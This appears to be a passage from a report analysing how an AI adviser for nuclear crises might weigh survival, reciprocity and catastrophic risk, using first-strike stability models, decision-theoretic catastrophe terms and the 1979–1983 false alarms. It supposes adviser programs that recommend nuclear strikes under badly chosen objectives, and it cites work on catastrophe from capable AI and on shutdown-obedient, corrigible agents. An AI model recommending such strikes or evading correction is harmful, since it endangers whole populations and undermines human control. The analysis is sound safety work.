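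Kent calculated a stability index by dividing each side's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second, then multiplying the two ratios. An index of 1 means that neither side gains by striking first, and an index near 0 means that at least one side could escape almost unharmed by doing so. He normally used it to compare one set of forces with another. He didn't think anyone could quantify the wider causes of instability in a crisis, such as stress, bad information and misread intentions, so he didn't intend the index as a guide for a President deciding what to do about four missiles.

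The definition of "value" involved an unstated decision about whose survival counted. For the Soviet Union, a single percentage covered the population, the industries that supported war, the forces that could fight abroad and the national leadership. American value was more concentrated, so 2,000 weapons could damage 80 percent of it but only about 55 percent of Soviet value. Anyone who used this calculus in an AI adviser would also adopt its definition of what counts as value.

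### Canavan's version, worked through

Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, a note from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives a simpler version with two identical sides. The inputs are:

- M, the number of missiles on each side: 1,000
- m, the number of warheads on each missile: 3
- p, the chance that one warhead destroys the missile it is aimed at: 0.6, so the missile's chance of surviving that warhead is q = 1 − p = 0.4
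- f, the fraction of its warheads that the first striker aims at the other side's missiles: 0.7
- 1/k, the number of value targets on each side: 1,000, so k = 0.001

The first striker sends the rest of its warheads at value targets:

F = (1 − f) × m × M = 0.3 × 3,000 = 900.

Each of the other side's missiles faces an average of f × m = 2.1 warheads and survives with probability 0.4 to the power 2.1, or about 0.146. The surviving warheads make up the second strike, S, all of which goes to value targets:

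S = m × M × q^(f × m) = 3,000 × 0.146 ≈ 438.

Canavan assumes that each additional warhead destroys less than the one before, so N warheads destroy a share 1 − e^(−kN) of the value targets. A side that strikes first suffers only the second strike and loses 1 − e^(−0.438) ≈ 0.355 of its value targets, while a side that waits suffers the first strike and loses 1 − e^(−0.9) ≈ 0.593.

The constant L does the same work as Kent's λ. It weighs damage a side fails to inflict on its opponent against damage to itself. The costs of striking first (C₁) and second (C₂) are

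C₁ = [(1 − e^(−kS)) + L × e^(−kF)] / (1 + L)

C₂ = [(1 − e^(−kF)) + L × e^(−kS)] / (1 + L).

L is small for a side that mostly wants to protect itself and large for one that mostly wants to hurt its opponent. When L is 0.3, C₁ is about 0.37 and C₂ is about 0.61.

### When pre-emption pays

Canavan used these costs to compare arsenals. The thresholds from here on are this report's own extension of the model. Suppose a leader cares only about damage at home, and peace costs nothing. Striking first costs 0.355 for certain, because the other side will retaliate with whatever it has left. Waiting costs 0.593 if the other side attacks and nothing if it doesn't. If P is the chance of an attack, striking first is cheaper when

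P × 0.593 > 0.355,

which means when P is above about 60 percent.

A larger survival weight doesn't change this. If the designers multiply the weight by ten, the loss from striking first is 3.55 and the loss from being struck first is 5.93, so the threshold is still 60 percent. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) defined the same threshold in general form and called it the critical risk. It equals the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first, both measured relative to peace. Any multiplier applies to both losses and cancels.

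When the objective includes something besides survival, the survival weight does matter, but raising it can make the program more likely to strike. Suppose the designers add a fixed penalty of 0.1 for striking first, as a crude norm of restraint. With a survival weight of 1, the threshold rises to (0.355 + 0.1) / 0.593, or 77 percent. If they then triple the survival weight, the threshold falls to 65 percent, because the penalty is now smaller relative to the rest of the objective. Designers who raised the survival weight as a safety measure would therefore weaken the norm.

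The intuition that fear of destruction restrains leaders is right in a different situation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is mostly about the race to build artificial general intelligence, includes a nuclear standoff in which waiting is safe and the only reason to strike is a prize. A first strike pays if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the opponent, D is the cost of the destruction that follows if it doesn't, and I is the cost of making the attempt. If I is negligible and π is 10 percent, the prize must be worth nine times the destruction, and doubling D doubles the prize needed. So a survival weight can hold back a state that hopes to gain something by attacking. It does much less for a state that expects an attack.

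Ellsberg worried about low thresholds because every warning system periodically produces ambiguous signs of attack, and a low threshold could make a strike look like a rational response to them. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) includes an extreme test scenario in which the briefing states that whoever strikes first will probably survive and whoever hesitates faces total annihilation. Given those facts, an adviser that counts only national survival will recommend striking on quite weak evidence of an attack.

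The probability of attack also depends on what each side thinks the other fears. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) analysed how a small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side allows for the other's fear. Two adviser programs with the same self-regarding objective could strengthen this effect if each treated the other's precautions as evidence of an attack.

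### Counting the other side's damage

Now let the program count damage to the other side as a harm too, with weight w. If the side that suffers the first strike always retaliates, the threshold becomes

P = (0.355 + 0.593w) / (0.593 + 0.355w).

The probability of attack above which striking first is the better choice is about 85 percent at half weight (w = 0.5). At full weight it is 100 percent, so even a certain attack gives no reason to strike first. With matched forces, striking first only moves the heavier damage from one country to the other, which is no improvement under a program that counts both countries equally. If the leader would not retaliate after an attack, waiting would lead to less total destruction, and striking first would never be the better choice once w passed about 0.40.

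Kent and Canavan gave the other side's damage the opposite sign, so their formulas treat it as something a country wants. Kent treated peace as having a lower cost than any nuclear exchange. But his formula gives peace a cost of 0.3, because neither side has suffered any damage, and gives a cost of only 0.13 to a war in which a country loses 10 percent of its value and destroys 90 percent of its opponent's. Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, accepts what the formula implies and assigns peace a cost of L / (1 + L) for the damage not inflicted on the opponent.

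In the worked case, with L at 0.3 and no penalty for peace, the threshold is 61 percent, almost the same as when L is zero. Adding the penalty lowers the threshold to 36 percent. Raising L to 0.6, a value Canavan describes as moderately aggressive, then lowers it to practically zero, so the formula would favour a first strike even when there was almost no chance of an attack.

Counting both populations equally is also a weaker safeguard against a first strike when the forces don't match. Suppose one side's warheads have a kill probability of 0.8 while the other's stay at 0.6. If the more accurate side counts only itself, it should pre-empt once the chance of attack passes about 16 percent. If it counts both sides equally, the threshold rises to about 73 percent. The threshold stays below 100 percent because the side's first strike would destroy so many missiles that the war would do less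 damage overall. Adding a harm to the rest of the world ten times as large as the total destruction of one side, and equally large whoever starts the war, raises the threshold to about 98 percent. A designer who wants the program never to recommend a first strike should therefore write a hard constraint, because even a very impartial objective will favor striking if the estimated chance of attack is high enough.

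### Objections to the arithmetic

Canavan concedes that the two costs in his formula are incommensurate, because they fall on different parties, and that they are formally not a sound basis for either side's decisions. He adds them because a weighted sum is simple. His main defence, in his 2001 paper, is that the results are plausible and not overly sensitive to L. In the 1997 case, the ratio C₁/C₂ rises only from 0.60 to 0.61 as L goes from 0 to 1, but it leaves out the cost of peace. But the same 2001 paper reports that halving L on both sides, from 0.6 to 0.3, turns a situation with significant limits on stability into one that is stable at most of the force levels considered.

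The version with w avoids part of this problem because it measures both countries' losses in destroyed targets. Somebody still has to decide how much a foreign target counts. If officials shared the views of the Americans who preferred bombing Mashhad to losing soldiers, they would probably choose a number close to zero.

A disagreement between Canavan and the political scientist Robert Powell shows how much a model's results depend on the targets it includes. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games that are completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage. Canavan replies that these games are stable because their payoffs assume a state would always submit to its adversary rather than choose a general nuclear war. In his own model, which covers strikes on missiles, airfields, ports and assets for recovery after an attack, striking first can be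 better for a state than doing nothing. Both can be right about the wars they describe. An adviser program that counted airfields and ports as "survival" would sometimes recommend a strike that a program counting the people living nearby would reject.

It's also doubtful that leaders have stable values for a program to copy. Canavan notes that each side can only infer how much its opponent wants to inflict damage, and that not knowing this matters more than the details of the forces. Even a government's own leader might agree in peacetime to count foreign deaths at half weight, then abandon that weight in the fifteen minutes before an apparent impact.

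Davis doubted that exchange calculations capture how such a leader would reason. At RAND he proposed knowledge-based models, which represent the beliefs and reasoning of different kinds of decision-maker instead of assuming that everyone minimises a cost. To find out what the models should contain, he wrote short stories that led plausibly to a first strike, checked them against research on human error, and arranged the results in a "fault tree" of conclusions that could lead a leader to attack. One is that going first offers the only chance of survival, however small. Another is that the final escalation has begun, so the country should strike while it can. Most of the conclusions involve desperation and fatalism more than calculation.

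A desperate leader can seem to be maximising the country's chance of survival without actually doing so. Suppose a leader thinks the country has a 2 percent chance of surviving if it strikes first and none if the other side does. Someone maximising the chance of survival would still wait unless an attack was more than 98 percent certain. But Davis notes that people tend to ignore low probabilities, and a frightened leader may well treat "very likely" as "certain". Striking then seems to offer the only hope of survival. A program could help by calculating how much the remaining doubt adds to the chance of surviving by waiting, provided that its own estimate of the danger was sound.

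Davis accepts that nobody can validate such models empirically, and that they are useful mainly for making assumptions and reasoning explicit. Ellsberg likewise called his own framework "in no sense a machine for providing answers". Davis thought the models could help design what leaders see during a crisis. He wanted constant reminders that even a first strike couldn't limit the damage enough to save the country, so that leaders would stop thinking they could secure national survival by going first. If they are true, such reminders seem a better way for an adviser to take survival into account than giving it a large weight. In Canavan's case, however, a display of expected damage would show 36 percent for striking first and 59 percent for waiting and being hit, which would support the dangerous idea that survival can be secured by going first. Davis acknowledged that such ideas can be correct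 when forces are highly unstable.

### What secure second-strike forces change

Forces that can survive a first strike reduce the advantage of going first, even if the objective stays the same. Ellsberg recommended submarines, airborne bombers and hardened or mobile missiles, as long as they replaced vulnerable weapons and did little to improve a side's own first strike. Suppose each side in Canavan's case adds 1,000 submarine warheads that the other can't find, and fires them all at value targets whether it strikes first or second. The first striker then expects to lose 76 percent of its value instead of 36, and the side that waits expects to lose 85 percent if the other attacks.

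| How the program treats damage to the other side | Threshold with vulnerable missiles only | Threshold with 1,000 secure warheads added |
|---|---|---|
| As a gain, weight 0.6 | about 0% | 64% |
| As a gain, weight 0.3 | 36% | 82% |
| Ignores it | 60% | 90% |
| As a harm, weight 0.5 | 85% | 96% |
| As a harm, weight 1 | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows assign a penalty to peace, as Canavan did in 2001. Secure forces raise the threshold for a selfish program slightly more than giving the other side half weight does, and they make a badly chosen weight less dangerous. They do this by making war worse for whoever starts it, which also means that more people die if deterrence fails.

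Missile defences can undo the effect. In Kent's terms, a country has assured survival if its defences could stop everything its opponent has, and conditional survival if they could stop only the weakened retaliation that follows its own first strike. In one illustrative case in his RAND memoir, each side can intercept 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first, 3,800 American warheads remain to retaliate and none get through. If the United States strikes first, 3,200 Soviet warheads get through in retaliation. For a Soviet adviser that counted only Soviet survival, striking first would be far better than striking second, and American planners would have to fear its advice.

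Kent and Thaler concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990) that nationwide defences built in competition with the other side's missiles generally erode stability, although a limited defence against accidental launches might not. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, has revived this concern. According to NDU Press' *WMD* (2025), merely pursuing the shield could, at least temporarily, threaten the secure second-strike arsenals that China and Russia want.

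AI could also weaken second-strike forces by helping attackers find them. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that plentiful sensors, AI processing of intelligence and precise conventional weapons may together threaten mobile nuclear forces. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment were more sceptical in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They argued that an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment in a vast and noisy ocean, and that the owners of mobile missiles could use decoys, tunnels and camouflage. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* agrees that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today but expects that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s.

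Suppose, in the worked case, that a new sensor lets whichever side strikes first destroy 900 of the other's 1,000 submarine warheads without using any missiles. The threshold for a program that counts only its own side drops from 90 percent to 49 percent. That is lower than the 60 percent it had before either side owned submarines, because the attacker's submarines still add to its first strike while the victim's add little to the reply. Designers who had tested the program against secure submarines would have to test it again, even though its weights had not changed.

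## How heavily to count an irreversible catastrophe

After choosing whose survival counts, designers still have to decide how much worse an all-out nuclear war is than everything short of it. A program might put the war on the same scale as the loss of a bomber squadron, or treat it as worse than the loss of any number of bombers. There are at least six ways to express this judgment mathematically, and depending on which one designers use, the same estimates can rank any of the three responses first.

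### Six forms of the catastrophe term

Suppose the adviser program estimates, for each response to the four missiles, the chance of all-out war and the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss counts only lost bombers and damaged credibility, which the country suffers whether or not war follows. In this invented case, waiting has a 2 percent chance of war and an ordinary loss of 10, dispersing the bombers has a 3 percent chance and a loss of 4, and striking has a 40 percent chance and a loss of 1.

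The simplest catastrophe term is a finite weight, W:

total cost = ordinary cost + W × chance of war.

Striking has the lowest total when W is below about 8, dispersal when W is between about 8 and 600, and waiting when W is above 600. A very large weight keeps the same formula but makes W so big that ordinary losses seldom matter. Lexical priority ranks options by their chance of war and uses ordinary losses only to break ties. The hard constraint in this comparison bars a nuclear strike while the warning rests on a single sensor. A cap on probability bars any option whose chance of war exceeds a limit. Conditional value at risk, a measure widely used in finance, averages only the worst fraction of possible outcomes.

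| Form of the catastrophe term (lower is better) | Wait | Disperse | Strike | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 1 | Strike |
| Finite weight of 100 | 12 | 7 | 41 | Disperse |
| Very large weight of 10,000 | 210 | 304 | 4,001 | Wait |
| Lexical priority | 2% | 3% | 40% | Wait |
| Hard constraint: no strike on one sensor | 10 | 4 | barred | Disperse |
| Cap on the chance of war at 5% | 10 | 4 | barred | Disperse |
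| Cap on the chance of war at 1% | barred | barred | barred | None |
| Average of the worst 5% (war costs 100) | 50 | 64 | 101 | Wait |
| Average of the worst 1% (war costs 100) | 110 | 104 | 101 | Strike |

The last two rows use a formula that *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) applies to generative AI models:

CVaR = the minimum over η of { η + E[max(0, loss − η)] / (1 − β) }.

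Here β is 0.95 for the worst 5 percent of outcomes, E means the average, and the best η is the level that the option's loss stays at or below in 95 percent of cases. For waiting, η is 10. War adds 100 to that loss in 2 percent of cases, so the measure is 10 + (0.02 × 100) / 0.05 = 50.

Using the worst 1 percent of outcomes instead of the worst 5 percent changes the advice from waiting to striking, even though it sounds more cautious. All three responses have at least a 1 percent chance of war, so the worst 1 percent of outcomes consists entirely of war for each. The measure therefore ignores differences in their chance of war and favors striking because its ordinary losses are small. A designer who wants to use this measure has to include a share of outcomes larger than the chance of war under the riskiest response, or distinguish between wars of different sizes.

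A cap on probability has no such reversal, but it ignores how far a loss exceeds the limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) contrasts a limit on the expected cost with a limit on how often the cost may pass a given line. If the line were a million deaths, a war that killed 2 million people and one that killed 2 billion would breach it equally. Conditional value at risk counts the difference, but only for outcomes included in the model. As *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) explains, the measure multiplies the probabilities of bad outcomes, so it cannot affect an outcome with a probability of zero. If the model leaves out the possibility that the other side might mistake dispersing bombers for an attack, no setting of β will make the measure account for it.

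### When tiny probabilities decide everything

A very large weight magnifies the effect of whichever catastrophe scenario the program contains. It seems to favour caution because, in the table, it favours waiting, but a different scenario can reverse that. Suppose an analyst adds one in which the other side, unless someone strikes it now, will release a weapon that kills everyone. The analyst gives this a chance of one in ten million and a weight of a billion, which adds 100 to the totals for waiting and dispersal. With the ordinary war still weighted at 100, those totals become 112 and 107, while the total for striking is 41, so the program recommends striking. Nobody has data that could distinguish a chance of one in ten million from one in ten billion.

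Philosophers call a ranking fanatical if it prefers a tiny chance of enormous value to a guaranteed modest amount. In Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. If value has no upper limit, some promise is large enough to outweigh the man's disbelief. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* describes Bostrom's 2009 argument as a compelling reduction to absurdity of fanatical views about self-interest, and lists several philosophers who would ignore small enough probabilities.

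Ignoring tiny probabilities also causes problems. Expected value is a sensible guide at moderate odds. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, one charity saves a person for certain and another has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000, which saves ten on average. A person who rejects fanaticism must stop reasoning this way somewhere between 1 percent and one in ten million. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that this means refusing attractive trades, and either ranking gambles with the same structure inconsistently or letting absurdly small differences in probability matter. A cutoff is also awkward for nuclear risk because the chance of war on any one day is very small. A program that ignored daily risks below one in a million could be ignoring a risk of about 1 in 2,700 a year.

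The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in 2009 while studying climate change. When people have little data on how bad the worst outcomes could be, the probability of larger losses may shrink more slowly than the losses grow. The expected loss is then infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works. Economists call this the dismal theorem. Setting a maximum loss keeps the expected loss finite, but the answer may then depend heavily on the maximum chosen.

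Measuring the tail more carefully doesn't get around this. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) trains programs to avoid rare, extreme losses by fitting a curve to the tail. Its formula for the average tail loss holds only when the curve's shape parameter is below 1, because with a heavier tail the average is infinite. In a test where the experimenters chose the true distribution, the method moved towards the known best answer using 2,000 simulated outcomes at each step, about 20 of them in the worst 1 percent. For nuclear war, simulated outcomes would only reflect the designers' assumptions about the tail.

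### Infinite weights and strict priority

An infinite weight would make the adviser program useless, even though it would settle how large the weight should be. The program would rate a 2 percent chance of war as just as bad as a 40 percent chance, because any positive chance of an infinitely bad outcome is itself infinitely bad. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the example of a doctor who can cure a fatal disease with any of three medicines, which carry risks of death of 20 percent, 1 percent and one in 100 million. The doctor should obviously choose the last, but all three medicines score the same if a death counts as infinitely bad.

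Lexical priority solves this by keeping two scores instead of one. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) derive it from an axiom they call Safety First, under which any chance of the worst outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one. This violates continuity, a standard assumption of decision theory. Continuity says that for a good, a middling and a terrible outcome, some gamble between the good and the terrible one is exactly as attractive as the middling one. They prove that without continuity at the worst outcome, the program should compare options first by the probability of safety and then by the expected value of the safe outcomes.

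In one illustration by Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent must reach a target on the far side of a dangerous region. Under a finite penalty it may take a short cut through the danger, while under lexical priority it goes around. The adviser program has no safe route, because every response carries some chance of war. It would therefore rank the responses by its estimates of that chance and consider ordinary losses only when two estimates were exactly equal, which would almost never happen. If it estimated the chance at 2.0001 percent for waiting and 2.0002 percent for dispersal, it would sacrifice every bomber for a difference far smaller than its own error. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that nobody can trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

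Rounding the chance of war to the nearest tenth of a percentage point would make the rule less brittle, because small differences would become ties that ordinary costs could break. But lexical priority would then be equivalent to a very large finite weight. If ordinary costs run from 0 to 10, any weight above 10,000 on the rounded chance of war gives exactly the same ranking, because a step of 0.001 in that chance outweighs the largest possible difference in ordinary cost. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses gaps between weights in this way for AI systems that people can correct or shut down. It ranks five goals, with deference to humans first and the assigned task last, and sets the gaps so that the higher goals dominate even when the estimates contain some error.

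### Thresholds, and what happens when every option fails

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who gives one goal strict priority over another has three ways to treat risk, each with a serious flaw. Forbidding every act that poses any risk to the higher goal rules out almost everything, while forbidding only acts that are certain to violate it rules out almost nothing. If they instead forbid acts whose risk exceeds a threshold, two acts that are permissible separately can be forbidden together.

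A 5 percent cap on the chance of war would produce this conflict quickly. Suppose dispersing the bombers and sending submarines to sea each carry an independent 3 percent chance of starting a war. The program would permit either move alone, but together they carry a 5.9 percent chance, so it would permit both only if someone entered them as separate decisions. Similarly, a government that accepted a 5 percent chance of war in each of ten crises would face a total chance of about 40 percent without ever exceeding its cap.

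Smith would keep lexical priority but ignore small risks, judging how small a risk is by how abnormal the outcome would be (roughly, how much explanation it would need) rather than by its probability. This may help the doctor, but it's hard to apply to a missile warning, because a nuclear attack would be highly abnormal and so would a failure that made a working warning system report one.

Another problem with caps is that an agent constrained by one may need to randomise between actions to follow the best policy, as Shakerinava and colleagues note. In the example, dispersal leaves 2 percentage points of unused risk under the 5 percent cap, and striking has a lower ordinary cost. A program that minimised ordinary cost could therefore disperse about 95 percent of the time and strike about 5 percent of the time, bringing the chance of war to exactly 5 percent. Designers would need to apply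 the cap to each action separately and forbid randomising between actions.

All three responses fail under the 1 percent cap, so the program needs another rule. It could choose the smallest breach (which is lexical priority again), stop ranking and hand the estimates to the leader, or fall back on a default action. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for strict priorities in AI, including obedience to a shutdown instruction, but concedes that they are much harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. It argues that they remain workable if the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state. A country that may have missiles on the way has no obvious safe state comparable to that of a coffee-fetching robot, which can usually stop where it is.

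A hard constraint on the action itself avoids several of these difficulties. A rule such as "never recommend a nuclear strike based on a single sensor" requires no estimate of the chance of war, and it always leaves a permissible option as long as waiting is available. An inspector can also check whether a system follows it. But the rule is crude, and it doesn't help choose between waiting and dispersing forces.

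### What it is worth to wait

None of these forms distinguishes mistakes that can be corrected from mistakes that can't. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why this distinction matters. A developer who builds on wild land cannot easily restore it, but one who waits can still build next year. If the developer expects to learn something by waiting, building now gives up the chance to act on it. The expected benefits of building now should therefore exceed the expected costs by enough to make up for losing that chance. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open option value.

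Canavan's missile case can show the size of the effect. A country loses about 36 percent of what it values if it strikes first and 59 percent if it is struck first. Suppose the chance of an attack is 70 percent, which is above the threshold at which striking first gives the lower expected loss. Striking now means a loss of 36 percent, while resolving never to strike first means an expected loss of 0.7 × 59, or about 41 percent, so striking is the better of these two options. But if a second sensor will show within five minutes whether an attack is coming, and the country could still strike first then, waiting reduces the expected loss to 0.7 × 36, or about 25 percent, because there is no war in the other 30 percent of cases.

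Delay usually does some harm. If waiting five minutes raises the damage from a real attack, it is still the better choice until that damage reaches about 51 percent. The country could give up roughly two-thirds of the advantage of going first and still do better by waiting for the sensor. This result depends on the sensor being reliable and reporting in time. If no new information will arrive before the missiles, waiting has no option value. A race also weakens the case for waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes the standard theory, in which the value of waiting rises with the harm a mistake would do, and argues that the prospect of coming second reduces that value.

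Both launching and waiting can have irreversible consequences. A country cannot recall a ballistic missile after launching it, but if it waits, it may lose bomber bases that it cannot restore. Option value favours waiting when launching would rule out more options than delaying would. This is usually true for a country whose submarines can retaliate later, and less clearly true for one whose missiles are all exposed.

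### Penalties for closing off the future

AI researchers have tried to build a similar caution into machines without listing every possible disaster. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase incurs a penalty because no later action leads back to an unbroken one. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed, looks at goals instead of situations. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, and the agent loses points for changing how well it could pursue them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula:

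adjusted reward = reward − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(default)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(default)),

where Qᵢ measures how well the agent could still achieve auxiliary goal i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the goals are reaching a ceasefire, returning the forces to routine duty and being able to retaliate tomorrow. Waiting is the default and scores 8, 9 and 5 on these goals. Dispersal scores 7, 7 and 8, and striking scores 1, 0 and 6. The absolute changes from waiting add up to 6 for dispersal and 17 for striking. Dividing by 22, the total score for waiting, gives penalties of about 0.27 and 0.77. If the reward is the negative of the ordinary cost, the program strikes when λ is below 6, disperses when it is between 6 and 22, and waits when it is above 22. The penalty counts against striking even though nobody entered a probability of war, but someone still had to choose λ and the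 goals, and those choices play the same role as W.

*Low impact agency* (2023) treats relative reachability and attainable utility preservation as members of one family. The first counts only losses, while the second also counts gains in ability, so half of its penalty for dispersal comes from an improved ability to retaliate. Counting that improvement is probably right in a crisis because it might alarm the other side, though the country's own generals may find the penalty perverse.

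Overman and Bayati replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which could be smaller AI models, and adjust λ during use so that the system becomes more cautious after a bad outcome and less cautious after a good one. Over many decisions this keeps the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target, as it did in their tests on software repair and text-based games. A nuclear adviser couldn't learn this way from real wars, because there might be no more decisions to make after the first bad outcome. Designers could perhaps calibrate it on exercises, if they trusted an exercise to resemble a crisis. The guarantee also requires a safe default action.

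### Whether doing nothing is a safe default

The relative reachability paper questions whether inaction is a good baseline, since an agent receives no penalty for harm that would also have happened if it had done nothing. It suggests that following the road would be a better default for a self-driving car, but says such defaults are hard to define for every task at once. The missile example has the same flaw, because waiting has zero penalty by definition, even if the missiles are real and waiting loses the base.

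It is also not always clear what doing nothing means once an alarm has sounded. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes a false alert in June 1980 in which the US Strategic Air Command, as a routine precaution, ordered bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines, while an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. If an adviser program had recommended doing nothing a few minutes later, that advice could have meant either letting the preparations continue or ordering everyone to stop, and the difference would matter to an adversary watching the airfields. A more useful default would specify a posture, such as keeping the bombers on the ground with engines off while calling the other country's government.

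*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a different reason to favour simple behaviour. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while simple or even random behaviour is safe, and it recommends limiting the system's capabilities. This result is a reason not to rely on any fixed catastrophe term, however carefully weighted. But random behaviour is safe only where dangerous actions are hard to find. A program that chose at random among the three responses would strike a third of the time, and the chance of war would average 15 percent.

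Waiting is also much safer for a country with secure submarines than for one with a few exposed missiles, regardless of the default in either country's program.

### What an alarm is worth

The catastrophe term multiplies a probability, and in a warning crisis that probability can move much faster than any weight. Suppose an indicator of imminent attack catches 99 percent of real attacks and misfires once in every 1,000 checks when no attack is coming. If p is the chance of an attack before the alarm, the chance afterwards is

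0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001 × (1 − p)).

On a calm day, p, the probability of an attack before any alarm, might be 1 in 10,000. An alarm then means a 9 percent chance of attack, because false alarms are about ten times as common as real ones. In a crisis, p might be 1 in 100, and the same alarm from the same equipment means about a 91 percent chance.

The first scoring example used weights of 3 for survival and 5 for reciprocity. With those weights, waiting scores 68, dispersal 41 and striking 7 at 9 percent. At 91 percent, waiting scores 36, dispersal 41 and striking 44. The program goes from strongly recommending waiting to narrowly recommending a nuclear strike with the same weights. It would recommend a strike for any starting estimate above roughly 1 in 180. That estimate would come from an intelligence analyst or another program, probably without the public debate that a survival weight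 might attract.

Even the 1 in 10,000 chance of attack assumed for calm periods is arguably too high. If the indicator checks once a day, that chance implies an attack about every 27 years, yet no nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack since these weapons spread beyond the United States. If the chance were one in a million, an alarm would mean only a 0.1 percent chance of attack.

If a second, equally good and independent sensor detects nothing during the crisis, the chance of attack falls from 91 percent back to 9 percent. This is the strongest practical argument for the hard constraint on single-sensor warnings, and it holds for any reasonable survival weight. But the sensors must be independent, and warning systems have failed to meet that condition.

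### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), Strategic Air Command headquarters and the Pentagon's command centre showed a large Soviet missile attack. The press reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because test software simulating an attack had somehow crossed into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Ten fighters took off, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation six minutes after the alert began, when satellites failed to confirm any missiles.

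A program that treated the three screens as independent sensors would have badly overestimated the odds of an attack. With the invented indicator and the calm estimate of 1 in 10,000, three independent alarms would put those odds at about 97,000 to 1 in favour. In fact, all three screens displayed the same error. The independent evidence came from the other warning systems, including the satellites, and they showed no launches.

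A failing 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. It put the digit 2 in place of some zeros in routine messages about the number of missiles detected, so the screens showed 2 incoming missiles and then 200. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday produce another false alert, but argued that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irretrievable. In Robert Gates's account, quoted by the National Security Archive, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski heard by telephone at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling the President when he learned in another call that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

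These incidents also suggest that a misfire rate of one in 1,000 may be too optimistic. There were at least five false alarms between 3 October 1979 and 6 June 1980, or about one every 50 days, including a supposed submarine missile off Oregon that the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes. That period was unusually bad, so the long-run rate was presumably lower. Still, if the indicator misfired once in 50 daily checks, an alarm in a crisis would mean a 33 percent chance of attack instead of 91 percent, and the same weights would favour waiting. William Odom, the White House officer who took the Oregon call, opposed plans for a fast launch on electronic warning that autumn. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that he thought the warning systems weren't good enough and the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

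None of the American alarms coincided with a crisis as severe as the one over Cuba in 1962. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that they might have ended worse if they had come during serious tension with Moscow or a Soviet missile test. Either condition would have raised p in the arithmetic above.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a tense time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Investigators later attributed the reports to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false partly because ground radar detected nothing and partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles.

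Petrov's second reason was that a real attack would probably begin with more missiles, which is evidence a simple alarm leaves out. Suppose only 1 real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Including this evidence in the crisis example cuts the chance of attack from 91 percent to about 29 percent, and the program recommends waiting. A designer could write Petrov's inference into the program, and it would probably help with most false alarms. But it would also make a small real attack, such as four missiles aimed at a single bomber base, look like a false alarm.

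## Writing reciprocity as a rule for answering the other side

A program that classifies the four missiles as real still needs a rule for responding to them. In the invented scores used so far, striking is the most reciprocal response to a real attack, waiting is the most reciprocal response to a false alarm, and both have the same weight. But returning harm and returning restraint are different commitments, and a government might value one much more than the other.

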